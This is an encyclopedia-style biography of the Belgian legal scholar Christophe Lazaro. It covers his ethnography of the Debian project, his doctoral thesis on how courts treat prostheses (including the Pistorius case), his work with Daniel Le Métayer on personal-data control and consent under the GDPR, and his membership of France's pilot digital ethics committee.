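# Christophe Lazaro, legal scholar of technology at UCLouvain

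## Training, early research and academic posts

Christophe Lazaro is a professor of law at UCLouvain, the French-speaking university in Louvain-la-Neuve, Belgium. He studies how new technologies affect people and the legal idea of a person. He began with online communities, went on to prostheses and implants, and more recently took up robots and artificial intelligence. He trained in law, philosophy and anthropology. His anthropological training is evident in his first book, which is based on fieldwork among programmers, and in his doctoral thesis, in which he follows judges at work. In December 2019 he joined the CNPEN, France's pilot committee on digital ethics.

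### Law in Namur, anthropology in Louvain-la-Neuve

ActuIA's *Christophe Lazaro*, an undated profile on a French news site, lists him as "licencié en droit", with further diplomas in philosophy and anthropology. Belgian law graduates held that title before the switch to bachelor's and master's degrees. The profile predates the site's 2020 article beside it, since it lists him as still a researcher in Florence. The notice for a lecture he gave in Australia, the UWA Institute of Advanced Studies' *Christophe Lazaro Lecture* (2020), lists the philosophy degree as graduate and the anthropology degree as post-graduate. These biographies don't give the years or the universities. Lazaro probably earned the law degree before September 2000, when his name first appears on a legal research project in Namur.

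That project belonged to the Centre de Recherches Informatique et Droit (CRID), a computing law centre at what is now the University of Namur. The centre held a conference for its fortieth anniversary in November 2021, according to the bookseller Libeurop (2021), so it dates from about 1980. Now called CRIDS, it has 64 members and nine units, which cover subjects ranging from electronic commerce and privacy to cybercrime and the ethics of technology. Its members have produced more than 2,500 publications, according to the CRIDS *Our team* page.

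The University of Namur's project register is the best guide to Lazaro's work there, though it gives dates for projects, not for his employment. From September 2000 to September 2001 he worked on bringing the European Union's Electronic Commerce Directive into Belgian law. In 2002 he helped draft three regulations under the resulting Belgian statute, then worked on two handbooks, one for internet users and one for website owners. In 2003 and 2004 he worked on a study for Luxembourg's economics ministry about settling consumer disputes online and out of court, and he returned to online dispute resolution in 2005. Between December 2006 and December 2009 he took part in three projects on profiling, the automated sorting of people by the data they leave behind. The last two were meant to produce a draft recommendation on data protection for the Council of Europe.

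This is practical legal work, in which a team of specialists supplies texts that public bodies need. The LAAP (Laboratoire d'Anthropologie Prospective) is the anthropology laboratory of another university, UCLouvain. Anthropologists of this sort spend months among a group of people to learn how they live and what they make of their own rules. A jurist at the CRID would ask which rules apply to a transaction, while an anthropologist would ask what the parties are doing when they invoke them. Few people work in both fields. The CRIDS's present list of members includes sociologists, communication scholars and ethicists as well as lawyers, but nobody gives anthropology as a field. Lazaro continued to work in both. In 2010, while he was in Namur's law faculty, he also reviewed for the Quebec journal *Anthropologie et Sociétés*, according to the University of Namur's *Université Laval* entry.

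### The Debian study

His main work as an anthropologist of the internet is *La liberté logicielle* ("software freedom"), a 253-page book that Academia-Bruylant published in Louvain-la-Neuve in 2008 as the second volume of the series *Anthropologie prospective*. A digital edition appeared in 2013. The book is about Debian, a project founded in 1993 whose volunteers assemble a complete operating system around Linux and give it away. Debian is free software, which means that anyone may run it, study its source code, change it and pass on copies. Many of its programs carry a "copyleft" licence, which uses copyright to require anyone who distributes a modified version to grant the same freedoms.

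Lazaro did the fieldwork between January and August 2006. According to Eyebiyi's (2011) review in *Anthropologie et Sociétés*, *Lazaro Christophe, 2008, La liberté logicielle*, he had no ready-made method for studying an online community and set out to do an ethnography confined to the internet, using Debian's website and discussion forums as his sites. He soon found this insufficient and added face-to-face interviews. The book's three parts are named after Debian's three versions. "Stable" explains the vocabulary and history of free software, "Testing" describes how the project governs itself, and "Unstable" examines why people take part.

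In that last part, Lazaro uses the idea of the gift to explain how many individuals, each with their own ideals and without a hierarchy above them, produce something in common. Anthropologists since Marcel Mauss have treated gifts as exchanges that bind people together, because whoever accepts one comes under some obligation to give in return. Debian's members included a version of this obligation in their founding document, the Social Contract, which promises to "give back to the free software community". Among other things, they send corrections and improvements to the original developers of the programs they have taken over.

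Cooperation also needs organisation, and here a shorter text of his in English goes into more detail. Lazaro (2009), in *From source code to text code*, put the project at about a thousand developers, most of them in North America and Europe, and more than 16,000 packages, meaning programs ready to install. Most developers write little of this software. They take existing programs and prepare them for Debian, so they must constantly read other people's licences. They work amid a mass of writing that Lazaro sorts into five kinds:

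- the Social Contract and the guidelines attached to it, which set out what the project stands for and nine tests of whether a licence is free;
- the licences themselves;
- a Constitution, which fixes the powers of the Project Leader, the committees and the developers, who vote;
- technical manuals, above all the Debian Policy, which anyone may propose to amend;
- some 160 discussion lists and their archives, where users and developers meet and where a newcomer who asks an old question may get a curt instruction to read the manual.

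Borrowing from the sociologist Bruno Latour, Lazaro calls these texts "actors" because they hold the group together and shape what its members do. His best example is the admission of new developers. A candidate first gains experience under a sponsor. An examiner then tests the candidate's technical skill and knowledge of the project's philosophy and procedures. One woman described receiving about 30 questions, which started with the Social Contract and moved on to hard points of licensing. She took a couple of nights to answer them, and weeks later her examiner replied with remarks and more questions. The procedure took 477 days on average and could take up to 691. Lazaro contrasts this with Ubuntu, a related project that had no such formal selection.

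During his fieldwork, Lazaro was able to observe the texts being used in a dispute. Debian keeps its official, wholly free system separate from a section called "non-free", which holds programs whose licences fail the nine tests. The Social Contract allows this because some users need those programs. Members had fought over the arrangement before, and in 2004 the developers voted on a proposal to abolish the section. In May 2006 Sun Microsystems, which owned the programming language Java, slightly changed Java's licence so that Debian could carry it in "non-free". Subscribers to the project's legal mailing list noticed a clause that might require Debian to pay compensation in circumstances common when software is passed on.

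A heated argument ran on the mailing list from 17 May to 20 June. Threads there normally lasted three or four days and stayed on topic, but this one split into many. The discussion moved from the clause to the project itself, including who could sign binding agreements on Debian's behalf and what standing contributors had if they knew the law but were not official developers. Some thought the project was selling its soul to a corporation. Others replied that users wanted Java and that working with Sun might lead the company to release it entirely as free software. Lazaro's mail program marked offensive messages with small hot peppers, and he had never seen so many.

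Lazaro concludes from the affair that people belong to Debian for many different reasons, and that the disputed section is part of what they belong to. He counts the section among the project's core values because the clause on non-free software survived and there was no mass departure. This inference goes a little far, since a compromise can also last because neither side has the votes to end it. The evidence is also narrow, because most of it comes from one mailing list that had attracted people who enjoy legal argument, and Lazaro grants that the effect on Debian as a whole is hard to measure. The study is much stronger as a record of how a point of contract law turned into an argument about who governs.

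Lazaro concludes that Debian's founding documents and rules of organisation, which are not legally binding, do not try to compel behaviour from outside. Following Nicolas Auray, who had written on Debian before him, he calls them an "institution", meaning a model that prompts people to act and invent, whereas law mostly sets limits. The reviewer, Eyebiyi, takes a sterner view and sees fairly strict legal and official mechanisms, within which members exercise their freedom. The admission procedure supports Eyebiyi's view, because a candidate who fails it cannot upload packages or vote, which is a real sanction even if no court would enforce it.

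Eyebiyi is too generous in also crediting Lazaro with opening a new field of research, because Lazaro's own notes cite a 2004 article by Auray on the Debian community. But others did later study Debian at length. Coleman gave a chapter of *Coding Freedom* to its ethics, and González de Requena Redondo wrote a Spanish doctoral thesis, *DelHau a la GPL* (2018), on how it holds together as a collective. Eyebiyi found Lazaro's book clear and easy to read despite some 60 pages of appendices, but unfinished, and says Lazaro admits this.

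### Florence, Lyon and the chair at UCLouvain

By the time the fieldwork ended, Lazaro had taken up a second subject, the "post-human" body and the rules that technology and law each impose on it. A doctoral project on this subject ran in his name in Namur from August 2006 to July 2008. Its outline, in the University of Namur's *Research on interactions between Law and Technology*, mentions radio chips under the skin and bodies that biotechnology might redesign. He pursued the same question at the European University Institute (EUI) in Florence, a postgraduate institution funded jointly by European states, but the date of his enrolment is not on record. Antoinette Rouvroy, a colleague on two of the profiling projects, also took her doctorate in Florence, in 2006, according to the University of Namur's *Antoinette Rouvroy* page.

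Lazaro kept research posts in Belgium while he was at the EUI. In a note to the 2009 text on Debian, he gives his affiliations as doctoral student at the EUI, research worker at the CRID in Namur and associated researcher at the LAAP. An undated profile from about the same time, by the Brussels arts association Constant, mentions only the CRID post, calls him a scientific collaborator there, and lists free software, implants and transhumanism among his interests.

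Lazaro defended his thesis, *La fabrication juridique d'un corps hybride*, on 12 December 2012. It deals with how courts handle prostheses and other devices joined to the body. His supervisor was Giovanni Sartor, whose fields include legal philosophy and computer law, according to his European University Institute (EUI) page. Serge Gutwirth of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel was co-supervisor. Loïc Azoulai of the EUI and Yves Poullet, who had led several of the Namur projects, sat on the examining board.

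No university record shows what post he held in the first two years after that. In October 2014 he began a project in Namur on people's power over their own data, under the sociologist Claire Lobet-Maris. By 2015 he was a postdoctoral research fellow at both the Namur centre and the Lyon site of Inria, France's national institute for computer science. *Control over Personal Data*, a journal article, lists both affiliations. Lazaro, who had once worked among programmers as an observer, wrote it with Daniel Le Métayer, a computer scientist and research director at Inria. An earlier version, *The control over personal data* (Lazaro and Le Métayer, 2015), came out as a report of Inria's privacy team, Privatics.

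The date of Lazaro's appointment at UCLouvain is not public, but he probably moved there between December 2016 and March 2020. UCLouvain's repository lists *L'humanité prothétique*, a talk he gave in Liège on 8 December 2016, under the Namur centre. By March 2020 he was Associate Professor of Law and Society at UCLouvain's Centre for Philosophy of Law, the title the UWA Institute of Advanced Studies used when it received him as a visiting fellow. He may have continued working at Namur after the move, since Namur also lists him as a researcher on a project that ran from January 2017 to December 2019.

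The Centre for Philosophy of Law is part of UCLouvain's institute for interdisciplinary research in law. According to UCLouvain, the centre has four research groups, on philosophy, fundamental rights, biodiversity and digital society. Its undated staff list, *Membres*, names Lazaro, a professor in the law faculty, among the heads of groups and research leaders but does not assign him to a group. He is also supervising Diana Mocanu's doctoral thesis on whether the law should treat an AI system as a person, a thing or something of its own kind, according to the *Members* page of CRIDES, another UCLouvain research centre.

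The chair combined his two disciplines. The CCNE, France's national advisory committee on ethics in the life sciences and health, lists him in an undated note as a professor at UCLouvain and still an associate researcher at the LAAP.

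## How courts deal with prostheses: the doctoral thesis

Lazaro defended his doctoral thesis, on how judges handle disputes over prostheses and implants, at the EUI in 2012. Its title, *La fabrication juridique d'un corps hybride*, means roughly "the legal making of a hybrid body". Lazaro uses "hybrid body" to mean a human body joined to a technical device. The title recalls *La fabrique du droit* (2002), Bruno Latour's ethnography of France's highest administrative court. Lazaro had already borrowed from Latour in his work on Debian. IRJS Éditions published the book version, *La prothèse et le droit*, in Paris in 2016.

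### From regulation to disputes

When Lazaro began, lawyers and ethicists were already arguing about implants and electronic chips, but mostly about what governments should permit in future. His own earlier project in Namur had a similar focus. Its outline, published by the University of Namur, proposes an analysis of the legal principles available to deal with such technologies. In the thesis, he asked how courts had decided past cases about bodies joined to devices, which is a narrower question and easier to answer.

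Lazaro studies courts because they are often among the first institutions that have to respond when a new technology disturbs some area of life. A judge has to decide the case at hand using existing law, while a parliament can wait. One can therefore watch law adapt to technical change in litigation. He calls his approach pragmatic, meaning that he follows how judges and parties handle a new technology in actual disputes. The word probably refers to a current in French sociology that studies how people argue and justify themselves in disputes, and has little to do with being practical.

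He follows two things through the cases. The first is disagreement about what the hybrid body is. The wearer of an artificial leg may regard it as a leg, for example, while an insurer regards it as equipment with a replacement cost. The judge has to deal with that disagreement and produce a single answer. The second is the means that everyone involved uses to reach an answer. Some come from outside the law, such as the classifications, measurements and statistics of biomedicine, and others are the law's own standards, categories and criteria.

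The thesis has three case studies, from labour law, anti-discrimination law and sports law, but its abstract doesn't name the disputes. The sports case is probably that of the South African runner Oscar Pistorius, since his was by far the best-known ruling on a prosthesis in sport when Lazaro was writing. His case also clearly shows how the two sorts of tools work together.

### Oscar Pistorius's running blades

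Pistorius was born in 1986 without fibulas, the thinner of the two bones in the lower leg, and surgeons amputated both his legs below the knee when he was 11 months old. He took up running in early 2004 to recover from a rugby injury (McArdle, 2008, *Just One of the Challenges of 21st-Century Life*). He raced on Cheetahs, J-shaped carbon-fibre blades made by the Icelandic company Össur, and by 2007 he was fast enough over 400 metres to enter races against non-disabled runners.

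In March of that year the IAAF, then the name of the world governing body for athletics, banned any "technical device that incorporates springs, wheels or any other element" that gives its user an advantage over athletes without one. It then asked Gert-Peter Brüggemann, a biomechanics professor in Cologne, to test Pistorius against five non-disabled runners of similar speed. Brüggemann's team found that he used about 25% less energy than they did at the same pace, and that the blades lost much less energy at each step than a human ankle does. On 14 January 2008 the IAAF declared him ineligible for its competitions.

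Pistorius appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, a private tribunal in Lausanne that settles most international sports disputes. The IAAF considered the blades a banned device, a spring more efficient than an ankle. Pistorius's side answered that they were imperfect replacements for his missing legs. A blade can return only the energy the runner puts into it, whereas muscles add their own. His lawyers also presented new measurements that American scientists had taken in Houston. The scientists found that his oxygen use was within the normal range for good runners and that he tired in the same way as those runners.

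The three arbitrators ruled for Pistorius on 16 May 2008. Because the IAAF had imposed the ban, it had to show that the blades more likely than not broke the rule. The arbitrators took "advantage" to mean an overall net advantage. If any benefit at any point in a race counted, a device would be illegal however much it hindered the runner everywhere else, and they thought that could not be right.

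Even if the Cologne measurements were all correct, most of them did not answer the question the arbitrators had now set. Brüggemann had been asked to study running in a straight line at speed, so his tests did not cover the start or the acceleration, where Pistorius was slow. With the Houston results against it as well, the IAAF could not prove a net advantage.

In Lazaro's terms, the oxygen readings, the comparison with five other runners and the medical classification that put Pistorius in class 43, for double amputees, are tools from outside the law. The category "technical device", the criterion of advantage and the burden of proof are tools from inside it. Neither kind could have decided the case alone, because the rule didn't specify how to measure an advantage and the laboratories couldn't determine which advantages mattered. The legal reading of one word determined which measurements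 were relevant, which is good evidence for Lazaro's view that judges do distinctive work here.

The arbitrators rejected Pistorius's separate claim that the ban was discriminatory. They reasoned that disability law entitled him to compete on the same terms as others, which left them to decide whether the blades put him on those terms. They limited the ruling to Pistorius and the model of blade he wore, and left the IAAF free to try again with better scientific evidence. They described any burden of judging such athletes one at a time as just one of the challenges of 21st-century life, a phrase McArdle took for his title.

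The ruling settled little, as another runner's case soon showed. Blake Leeper, an American who also ran the 400 metres on carbon-fibre blades after a childhood amputation, ran fast enough to qualify for major competitions in 2018. By then the athletics federation had changed its rules so that athletes had to prove that their prostheses gave them no advantage. In October 2020 the same tribunal struck down that burden of proof but still ruled against Leeper. It found that his blades made him several inches taller than he could have been with biological legs, and therefore faster. His natural height was estimated with a formula based on other people's body proportions, and Leeper objected that the samples behind it included no Black subjects.

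He then appealed to Switzerland's Federal Tribunal, which rejected the appeal on 2 June 2021. Swiss judges review the substance of such awards only for conflict with public policy, according to a survey of their case law published by AHJUCAF, an association of supreme courts in French-speaking countries. So the arbitrators' choice of measurement largely stood, and his eligibility to race depended on a statistical formula from outside the law.

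### Prostheses at work and in discrimination law

Sport is unusual because its rules demand a comparison between bodies. In labour law the question may be simpler, such as whether a worker has been hurt. In December 2010 a security guard at a South Korean apartment complex slipped while clearing snow and broke his artificial leg. The public insurer for work accidents refused his claim because the law covered only injuries and his body was unhurt. In July 2014 South Korea's Supreme Court sided with the guard, reasoning that an artificial leg does the work of a leg, so breaking one can be an injury. The judgment came after Lazaro's thesis, but the case raises the sort of problem he describes, in which a body does not fit well into an old category such as "injury".

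Anti-discrimination law raises another difficulty, because a device can remove the disadvantage that made its user eligible for protection. In the standard example, the US case *Sutton v. United Air Lines* (1999), the airline rejected twin sisters who had applied to be pilots because they were severely short-sighted without glasses, although they saw normally with them. The Supreme Court held that judges should assess a disability with any corrective device in place, so the sisters were not disabled and could not sue under the disability statute. Congress reversed the rule in 2008 and told courts to ignore the benefit of prostheses, hearing aids and similar aids, but kept an exception for ordinary glasses and contact lenses.

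Lazaro concludes that judges in these disputes reconcile a person's emancipation through technology with that person's integration into a common order. The Pistorius award fits this well. Blades let a man without lower legs run at an elite level, and the arbitrators found a way for him to compete without giving up the shared rules of the race. *Sutton* fits less well. The sisters' glasses had freed them from nearly every effect of poor eyesight, and the court treated that success as a reason to deny them protection. Judges usually have to rule for one side, and sometimes they sacrifice one of the two values in doing so.

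### Persons, things and products

A more traditional jurist would begin by classifying the prosthesis. Western legal systems divide the world into persons and things, and a prosthesis starts as a thing, a manufactured product for sale. Nevejans (2018), in *La robotisation de l'homme au regard du droit*, argues that a robotic device moves from the category of things to that of persons when it helps to repair a human being, which considerably affects civil liability, the law of compensation for harm. As the therapeutic purpose fades, the case for treating the device as part of the person weakens, and the hybrid body starts to raise questions about fundamental rights.

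Compensation depends on whether the law treats the damage as property damage or bodily injury. Someone who smashes another person's bicycle owes the cost of a bicycle, whereas someone who breaks another person's leg may also owe compensation for pain and lost mobility. French law already comes close to Nevejans's position in road accident cases. A 1985 statute applies the rules for bodily injury to the cost of medically prescribed appliances, and these rules are more lenient toward victims who were partly at fault than the rules for damaged property. The test is whether the appliance was prescribed, which indicates a therapeutic purpose and is something any judge can check.

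An advantage of Nevejans's account is that wearers, insurers and manufacturers could all know in advance how the law would treat a prosthesis. But it depends on a line between restoring a body and human enhancement, the use of technology to raise capacities above normal functioning. Lazaro (2018) later observed in *Métamorphoses du corps et métaphores* that increasingly sophisticated prostheses feed the belief that such enhancement is possible. In the Pistorius case, both sides knew that he could not run without blades, but they disagreed about whether the blades took him past normal. What counted as "normal" also depended on which runners he was measured against and over which part of the race. The rule on technical devices would not have applied if the blades had counted as part of his person from the start, but the arbitrators never treated them that way. Lazaro's approach handles such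 cases better because it allows the status of the device to result from the dispute. Nevejans's rule probably works better for ordinary cases, such as a broken artificial leg, where nobody seriously doubts what the device is for.

Lasserre (2017), in *Quels risques et quelles responsabilités juridiques liés à l'artificialisation du corps ?*, considers an earlier stage, before anyone wears the device. She assigns the law three tasks: to control which devices reach the market, to protect the victims of defective ones, and to protect the human person more generally. She thinks the law has done the first badly. Under the European rules she criticises, manufacturers needed a certificate that their product met essential health and safety requirements, but they paid the bodies that issued the certificates and supplied the information those bodies relied on. Medicines faced much stricter checks.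 Lasserre blames European law for giving priority to the free movement of goods. Her example is the scandal over the French company PIP's breast implants, which the United States had barred as early as 2000.

The European Union adopted two stricter regulations in 2017. They tightened control of the certifying bodies, improved access to clinical data, required manufacturers to monitor their products after sale, and created a central database. Lasserre welcomed them but thought they did not go far enough. She also wanted the same rules to apply to enhancement devices if their use spread. One of the regulations does cover some products without a medical purpose, including certain brain-stimulation equipment.

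Although their subjects differ, Lasserre and Lazaro both think that jurists always arrive after the technology and start with the legal instruments they already have. Her historical example also supports his choice of material, because the judges acted before parliament, as he says they often do. In 1896 France's highest civil court held an owner liable without fault after a machine killed a worker, and parliament passed a general law on work accidents two years later. Unlike Lazaro, she wants lawmakers to act before the next generation of devices is in people's bodies.

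Past rulings cannot supply that kind of law. Three case studies can show in detail how courts stretch a category and which evidence persuades a judge, but they cannot show how often courts reason this way, particularly when the cases come from fields with different rules. Litigation also leaves out people who settled, could not afford a lawyer or never learned that a device had harmed them, as well as technologies that no one has yet fought over. Courts can also take a long time to intervene. PIP's implants left the French market in 2010, but a Paris appeal court did not find the German certifier, TÜV Rheinland, negligent until May 2021.

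## Later writing and teaching on bodies, data, robots and AI

### The prosthesis as a metaphor

After studying how judges deal with artificial limbs in his thesis, Lazaro examined how scholars use the word "prosthesis" in a 2018 article in the journal *L'Homme et la société*, part of a collection on the "man-machine". He observes that over the previous ten years the word had become the standard way to think about any joining of bodies and devices, in both the natural and social sciences. The word suits this use because an artificial leg is a familiar example of an object that is also part of a body. Writers can extend it to a chip under the skin or a smartphone, and it eventually becomes a metaphor for humanity's technological destiny.

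Lazaro thinks the metaphor hides real differences. He examines three usual meanings of the word in science and technology studies, the field that looks at how societies and technologies shape each other. From these he draws three figures: the anthropos, the cyborg and the posthuman. In his view, each involves different assumptions about what humans are and different claims about what they ought to become.

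These terms have fairly settled uses. *Anthropos*, Greek for "human being", is usually associated with the idea that people have always completed themselves with tools, so a carbon-fibre leg belongs to the same history as a flint axe. The cyborg is part organism and part machine, and writers use it to question whether the two were ever clearly separate. The posthuman is a being that has moved beyond the limits of the human species.

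The article's stated aim is to question the idea of human enhancement, and the distinction helps. Believers in enhancement can argue that humans have always relied on tools, so enhancing implants are just the next step. This argument moves from the anthropos to the posthuman, using a premise about what people have always done to support a conclusion about what they should want next. The word "prosthesis" makes that shift hard to notice.

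Refuting a bad argument for enhancement leaves open whether enhancement is possible or desirable, which has to be judged by looking at the devices and the people who wear them. Jarrassé, a robotics researcher, does this in *The Myth of Human Enhancement* (2017). He accepts that restoring an amputee's sense of touch or attaching an artificial arm directly to the bone holds great promise for patients, but he considers such work very modest compared with the cyborgs of film and denies that prostheses turn their wearers into man-machines. David Le Breton takes a similar view in his preface to *Corps et prothèses* (2020), edited by Gourinat, Groud and Jarrassé. He contrasts transhumanists, who see prostheses as leading the way to a society without illness or death, with the book's contributors, who study how people use prostheses and regard them as palliatives.

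### What control over data assumes

In his work on personal data with the computer scientist Daniel Le Métayer, Lazaro had already examined a related hope, that the right equipment makes people masters of their situation. They wrote while the European Union was negotiating the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main law on personal data. The European Commission had proposed it in January 2012, promising to put individuals in control of their data. The Union adopted it in 2016 (Ducuing, 2025, *Data Control or How the GDPR Engages with Data Commodification*).

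In their 2015 article on control, Lazaro and Le Métayer examine control in the sense of people's power over information about themselves, rather than the surveillance that states and companies exercise over people. Alan Westin gave this idea its best-known formulation in 1967, when he described privacy as people's claim to decide "when, how, and to what extent" others receive information about them. Some later writers understood this as managing one's own disclosures. Others, mostly American, understood it as ownership, which would allow people to trade their data.

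Both versions assume a person who knows his or her own goals, weighs the costs and benefits of disclosure, and acts on the result independently of others. In a note to the report version of the article, Lazaro and Le Métayer add that this view of the person goes with a view of devices as mere tools that carry out a plan their user has already made. Lazaro's research on prostheses had given him good reason to doubt this view of devices, since a blade or an implant changes what its wearer can plan to do.

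The first problem with the assumption is psychological. Drawing on work by Alessandro Acquisti and Jens Grossklags, Lazaro and Le Métayer point out that people rarely know who collects their data or what happens to it. Even with full information, they could not process it all, so they rely on rules of thumb and keep the default settings. They also give data away for small immediate rewards, because any harm is distant and uncertain. People even seem to disclose more when they feel in control, whether or not they are. If so, a privacy dashboard could reassure its users and lead them to disclose more.

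Even if users were perfectly rational, a right over their own data would leave other problems unsolved. A genetic profile contains information about relatives who never consented. Organisations build profiles at least as much from data that the law does not count as personal, and computer scientists can often re-identify people in supposedly anonymous records.

Lazaro and Le Métayer then find that technology can enforce few of a user's decisions. Users can delete cookies or block advertisements on their own devices, but once their data are on a company's server they have to trust the company. Browsers let users send websites a "Do Not Track" signal, but no law required websites to respect it, and many ignored it.

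Good design can sometimes protect privacy without requiring a decision from the user, which Lazaro and Le Métayer call "privacy by architecture". For example, an electricity meter can calculate the bill inside the home and send the supplier only the quarterly amount, with cryptography to stop the customer from cheating. This protects people who never think about privacy, but somebody else has to decide on the design, so Lazaro and Le Métayer accept that it is a collective form of control.

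The Commission understood part of the problem, and its 2012 communication on the reform combined individual rights with duties for organisations, such as assessing the risks of their processing in advance. Even its public brochure, *Take control of your personal data*, mentioned privacy-friendly default settings and the duty to report data breaches. Lazaro and Le Métayer still think that policymakers designed the system around self-sufficient individuals making their own choices, and did not seriously ask what people were supposed to control or who was capable of controlling it.

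They propose sharing the work of control. Companies would keep secure logs of what they do with personal data, and independent auditors would check them. Data protection authorities would supervise the auditors, and companies that broke the rules would face legal sanctions. Users could also help one another, as they do in Terms of Service; Didn't Read, a project that turns volunteers' analyses of websites' terms into simple ratings. The auditing scheme is the most convincing part, since it works without the user's attention. The more general call for new forms of cooperation between people, institutions and companies is vague and leaves open who would decide when their interests conflict.

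### When consent counts

The other article, Lazaro and Le Métayer's *Le consentement au traitement des données à caractère personnel* (2015), deals with consent, the main legal means by which people are supposed to exercise control. It compares data protection with medicine and contract law, where jurists have argued about consent for longer. A German library catalogue dates the article to 2014, the year of the journal volume, but it must have come out later, since its notes cite web pages consulted on 21 January 2015.

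Doctors, like internet companies, know much more than the people they deal with and have more power to act. Informed consent took hold in medicine only after the Second World War, and its use in research on human subjects followed the Nuremberg trial over experiments on camp prisoners. French law now allows patients to refuse treatment even at the risk of their lives, although the doctor must do everything possible to persuade them to accept essential care. Critics object that patients often do not understand what doctors tell them and that hospitals collect consent on standard forms. One of these critics, Jay Katz, asked in a 1977 title whether informed consent was a fairy tale. Lazaro and Le Métayer probably had him in mind when they titled their other article "True Remedy or Fairy Tale?"

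Contract law began from the assumption that the parties are free and equal. In the twentieth century, legislators added protections for consumers, who usually cannot negotiate the terms they sign. Sellers must provide information, unfair terms do not bind the buyer, and people who buy at a distance have 14 days to change their minds.

From the comparison, Lazaro and Le Métayer derive four criteria for judging how much a person's consent should count:

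- the balance of power, including differences in knowledge and the lack of any real alternative;
- whether the person can withdraw consent in practice;
- the impact of consenting or refusing, on other people as well as on the person who decides;
- whether the situation is routine or exceptional.

In joint work, Lazaro argues that consent has the best claim to legitimacy when the parties are roughly equal, withdrawal is possible, little is at stake and the situation is routine. When all these conditions are reversed, the law should seriously doubt it. Most cases fall in between, so he wants lawyers to stop treating consent as simply present or absent.

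They test the Commission's draft against these criteria. The draft made consent invalid wherever there was a "significant imbalance" between the person and the organisation. They welcome the idea but warn that, taken literally, it would invalidate consent for most exchanges of data on the internet. The draft also gave people a right to withdraw consent at any time. To honour this right fully, a company would have to find and erase every copy of the data, and users would need alternative services to switch to. The draft also required explicit consent every time, which they consider too rigid for harmless routine situations because people who face constant requests click "yes" without thinking. The final regulation generally requires only "unambiguous" consent and keeps explicit consent for more sensitive matters, such as health data.

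Routine is the weakest of the four criteria. Lazaro and Le Métayer count it in favour of consent, but their own evidence shows that habit makes people consent without thinking. In their example, a phone application that reads the user's location once to choose a language is harmless, while one that reads it regularly and passes the results to an advertising company lets that company trace all the user's movements. The second practice is more routine, but the first is acceptable because its impact is low, and impact is already a separate criterion.

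They would sort cases into three classes. In the first, people could consent freely and the law would correct defects afterwards. In the second, consent would be valid only with strict safeguards, and in the third, the law would not accept it at all. They cite a Belgian insurance law that forbids communicating genetic data as a precedent for the third class. The case for such a ban is strong, because if healthy applicants could volunteer good test results, insurers would draw conclusions about everyone who stayed silent. Where the law does accept consent, they want it to be conditional, so that people can revoke it based on what the company actually does with their data.

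Defenders of consent can reasonably reply that evidence of people choosing badly about their data does not show that an official or an engineer would choose better for them. People also differ in how much privacy they want. There is similar evidence of poor understanding in medicine, yet French law still leaves the decision to the patient. Lazaro and Le Métayer themselves, citing Katz, describe the patient's right to refuse as a "right to be unreasonable".

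This reply works best where the person who consents also bears the consequences. It works badly for genetic data or for profiles that affect other people, where Lazaro and Le Métayer can answer that the law often limits contracts for reasons other than protecting people from themselves. Despite the talk of fairy tales, they find it hard to imagine that consent could lose all legitimacy in everyday situations, and they think its force is clearest when someone says no.

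Some later critics are blunter. According to a passage quoted in Connected by Data's *Giving us more information and controls is not fixing this problem*, better design cannot repair a system in which individuals manage their own privacy, and government needs to intervene. Still, the idea of control has survived. In *The Case Against Idealising Control* (2018), a teacher of privacy law reports that it dominates students' definitions of privacy every year, and that most people in industry and policy think in the same terms.

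### Robots, AI and work with students

Lazaro's research subjects now include robots and AI, according to his CNPEN profile. The profile does not give his views on who should pay when a robot injures someone or whether a machine could be a legal person.

The data articles do not answer those questions either. Lazaro and Le Métayer write that people share control with "non-human actors", using "actor" in Latour's sense, which Lazaro had already applied to Debian's texts. In this sense the word implies nothing about rights or duties, so the phrase is not a step towards legal personality for machines. In the auditing scheme, the legal obligations fall on the organisations that process data, not on their software.

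His students have taken up AI more directly. He supervised Diana Mocanu's doctoral research on the legal status of AI systems and a master's thesis in UCLouvain's law faculty, Canvat (2020), *De l'intelligence artificielle dans la pratique du droit*. The thesis covers the treatment of AI in European law, its effects on lawyers' work, and ethics. Canvat describes what he calls the "common lawisation" of continental law, presumably a drift from reasoning with codes towards reasoning with past judgments, which legal software can search and compare. He also argues for a "technophile" ethics that sets aside the usual opposition between judging acts by their consequences and judging them by duties. He is much more enthusiastic about technology than Lazaro is in his articles on data or the body.

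## Work on France's digital ethics committee

### A pilot committee

The CCNE, France's bioethics committee, dates from 1983. In September 2018 it offered to help set up a similar body for digital technology. On 15 July 2019 the Prime Minister wrote to the CCNE's president asking for a pilot version. This became the CNPEN, which first met on 4 December 2019. It worked under the CCNE's authority, on the same model and in the same Paris offices.

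The CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2020), a collection of its early texts, lists 27 members, including Lazaro. The members included computer scientists, philosophers, doctors, lawyers and representatives of civil society. Claude Kirchner, an emeritus researcher at Inria, was the director. Going by the biographies on the CNPEN website, Lazaro was the only member whose university was outside France, and one of two with a background in anthropology, along with Éric Germain, a historian and anthropologist of religions who had coordinated the armed forces ministry's thinking on the ethics of new technologies.

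The committee mainly produced opinions, which are formal advisory texts with recommendations but no legal force. The Prime Minister gave it three initial subjects: chatbots, automated vehicles, and artificial intelligence in medical diagnosis. It could also choose its own, and soon did so because of the Covid-19 epidemic. By July 2020 it had published three bulletins, on digital solidarity and the tracking of infected people, on misinformation, and on telemedicine. At the request of two ministers, it also wrote an opinion on digital tools for ending the lockdown. The opinion on automated vehicles followed in April 2021 and the one on chatbots in September 2021. The committee adopted the opinion on medical diagnosis jointly with the CCNE in November 2022, according to the hospital magazine Hospitalia.

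### Lazaro's membership

Lazaro was still listed as a member in the CNPEN's *Le « véhicule autonome »* (2021), or Opinion 2, which the committee adopted on 7 April 2021. He was not in the working group that prepared it or in those for the three Covid bulletins. The committee adopted Opinion 3, on chatbots, on 15 September 2021. An annex to the English version, the CNPEN's *Ethical Issues of Conversational Agents* (2021), lists him after the working group, under "Also contributed", with a specialist from the CNIL (France's data protection authority), the group's secretary and Germain. The annex doesn't describe what these four did.

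The list of committee members at the end of the same document has only 26 names, the same as in April but without Lazaro's. Opinion 8, of January 2024, also leaves him out. The committee's English web page still showed his portrait and biography in June 2025, but this is weak evidence that he was still a member, because the page also described Valéria Faure-Muntian as a member of parliament, and her term had ended in 2022. He probably left after April 2021, but no document gives a date or a reason.

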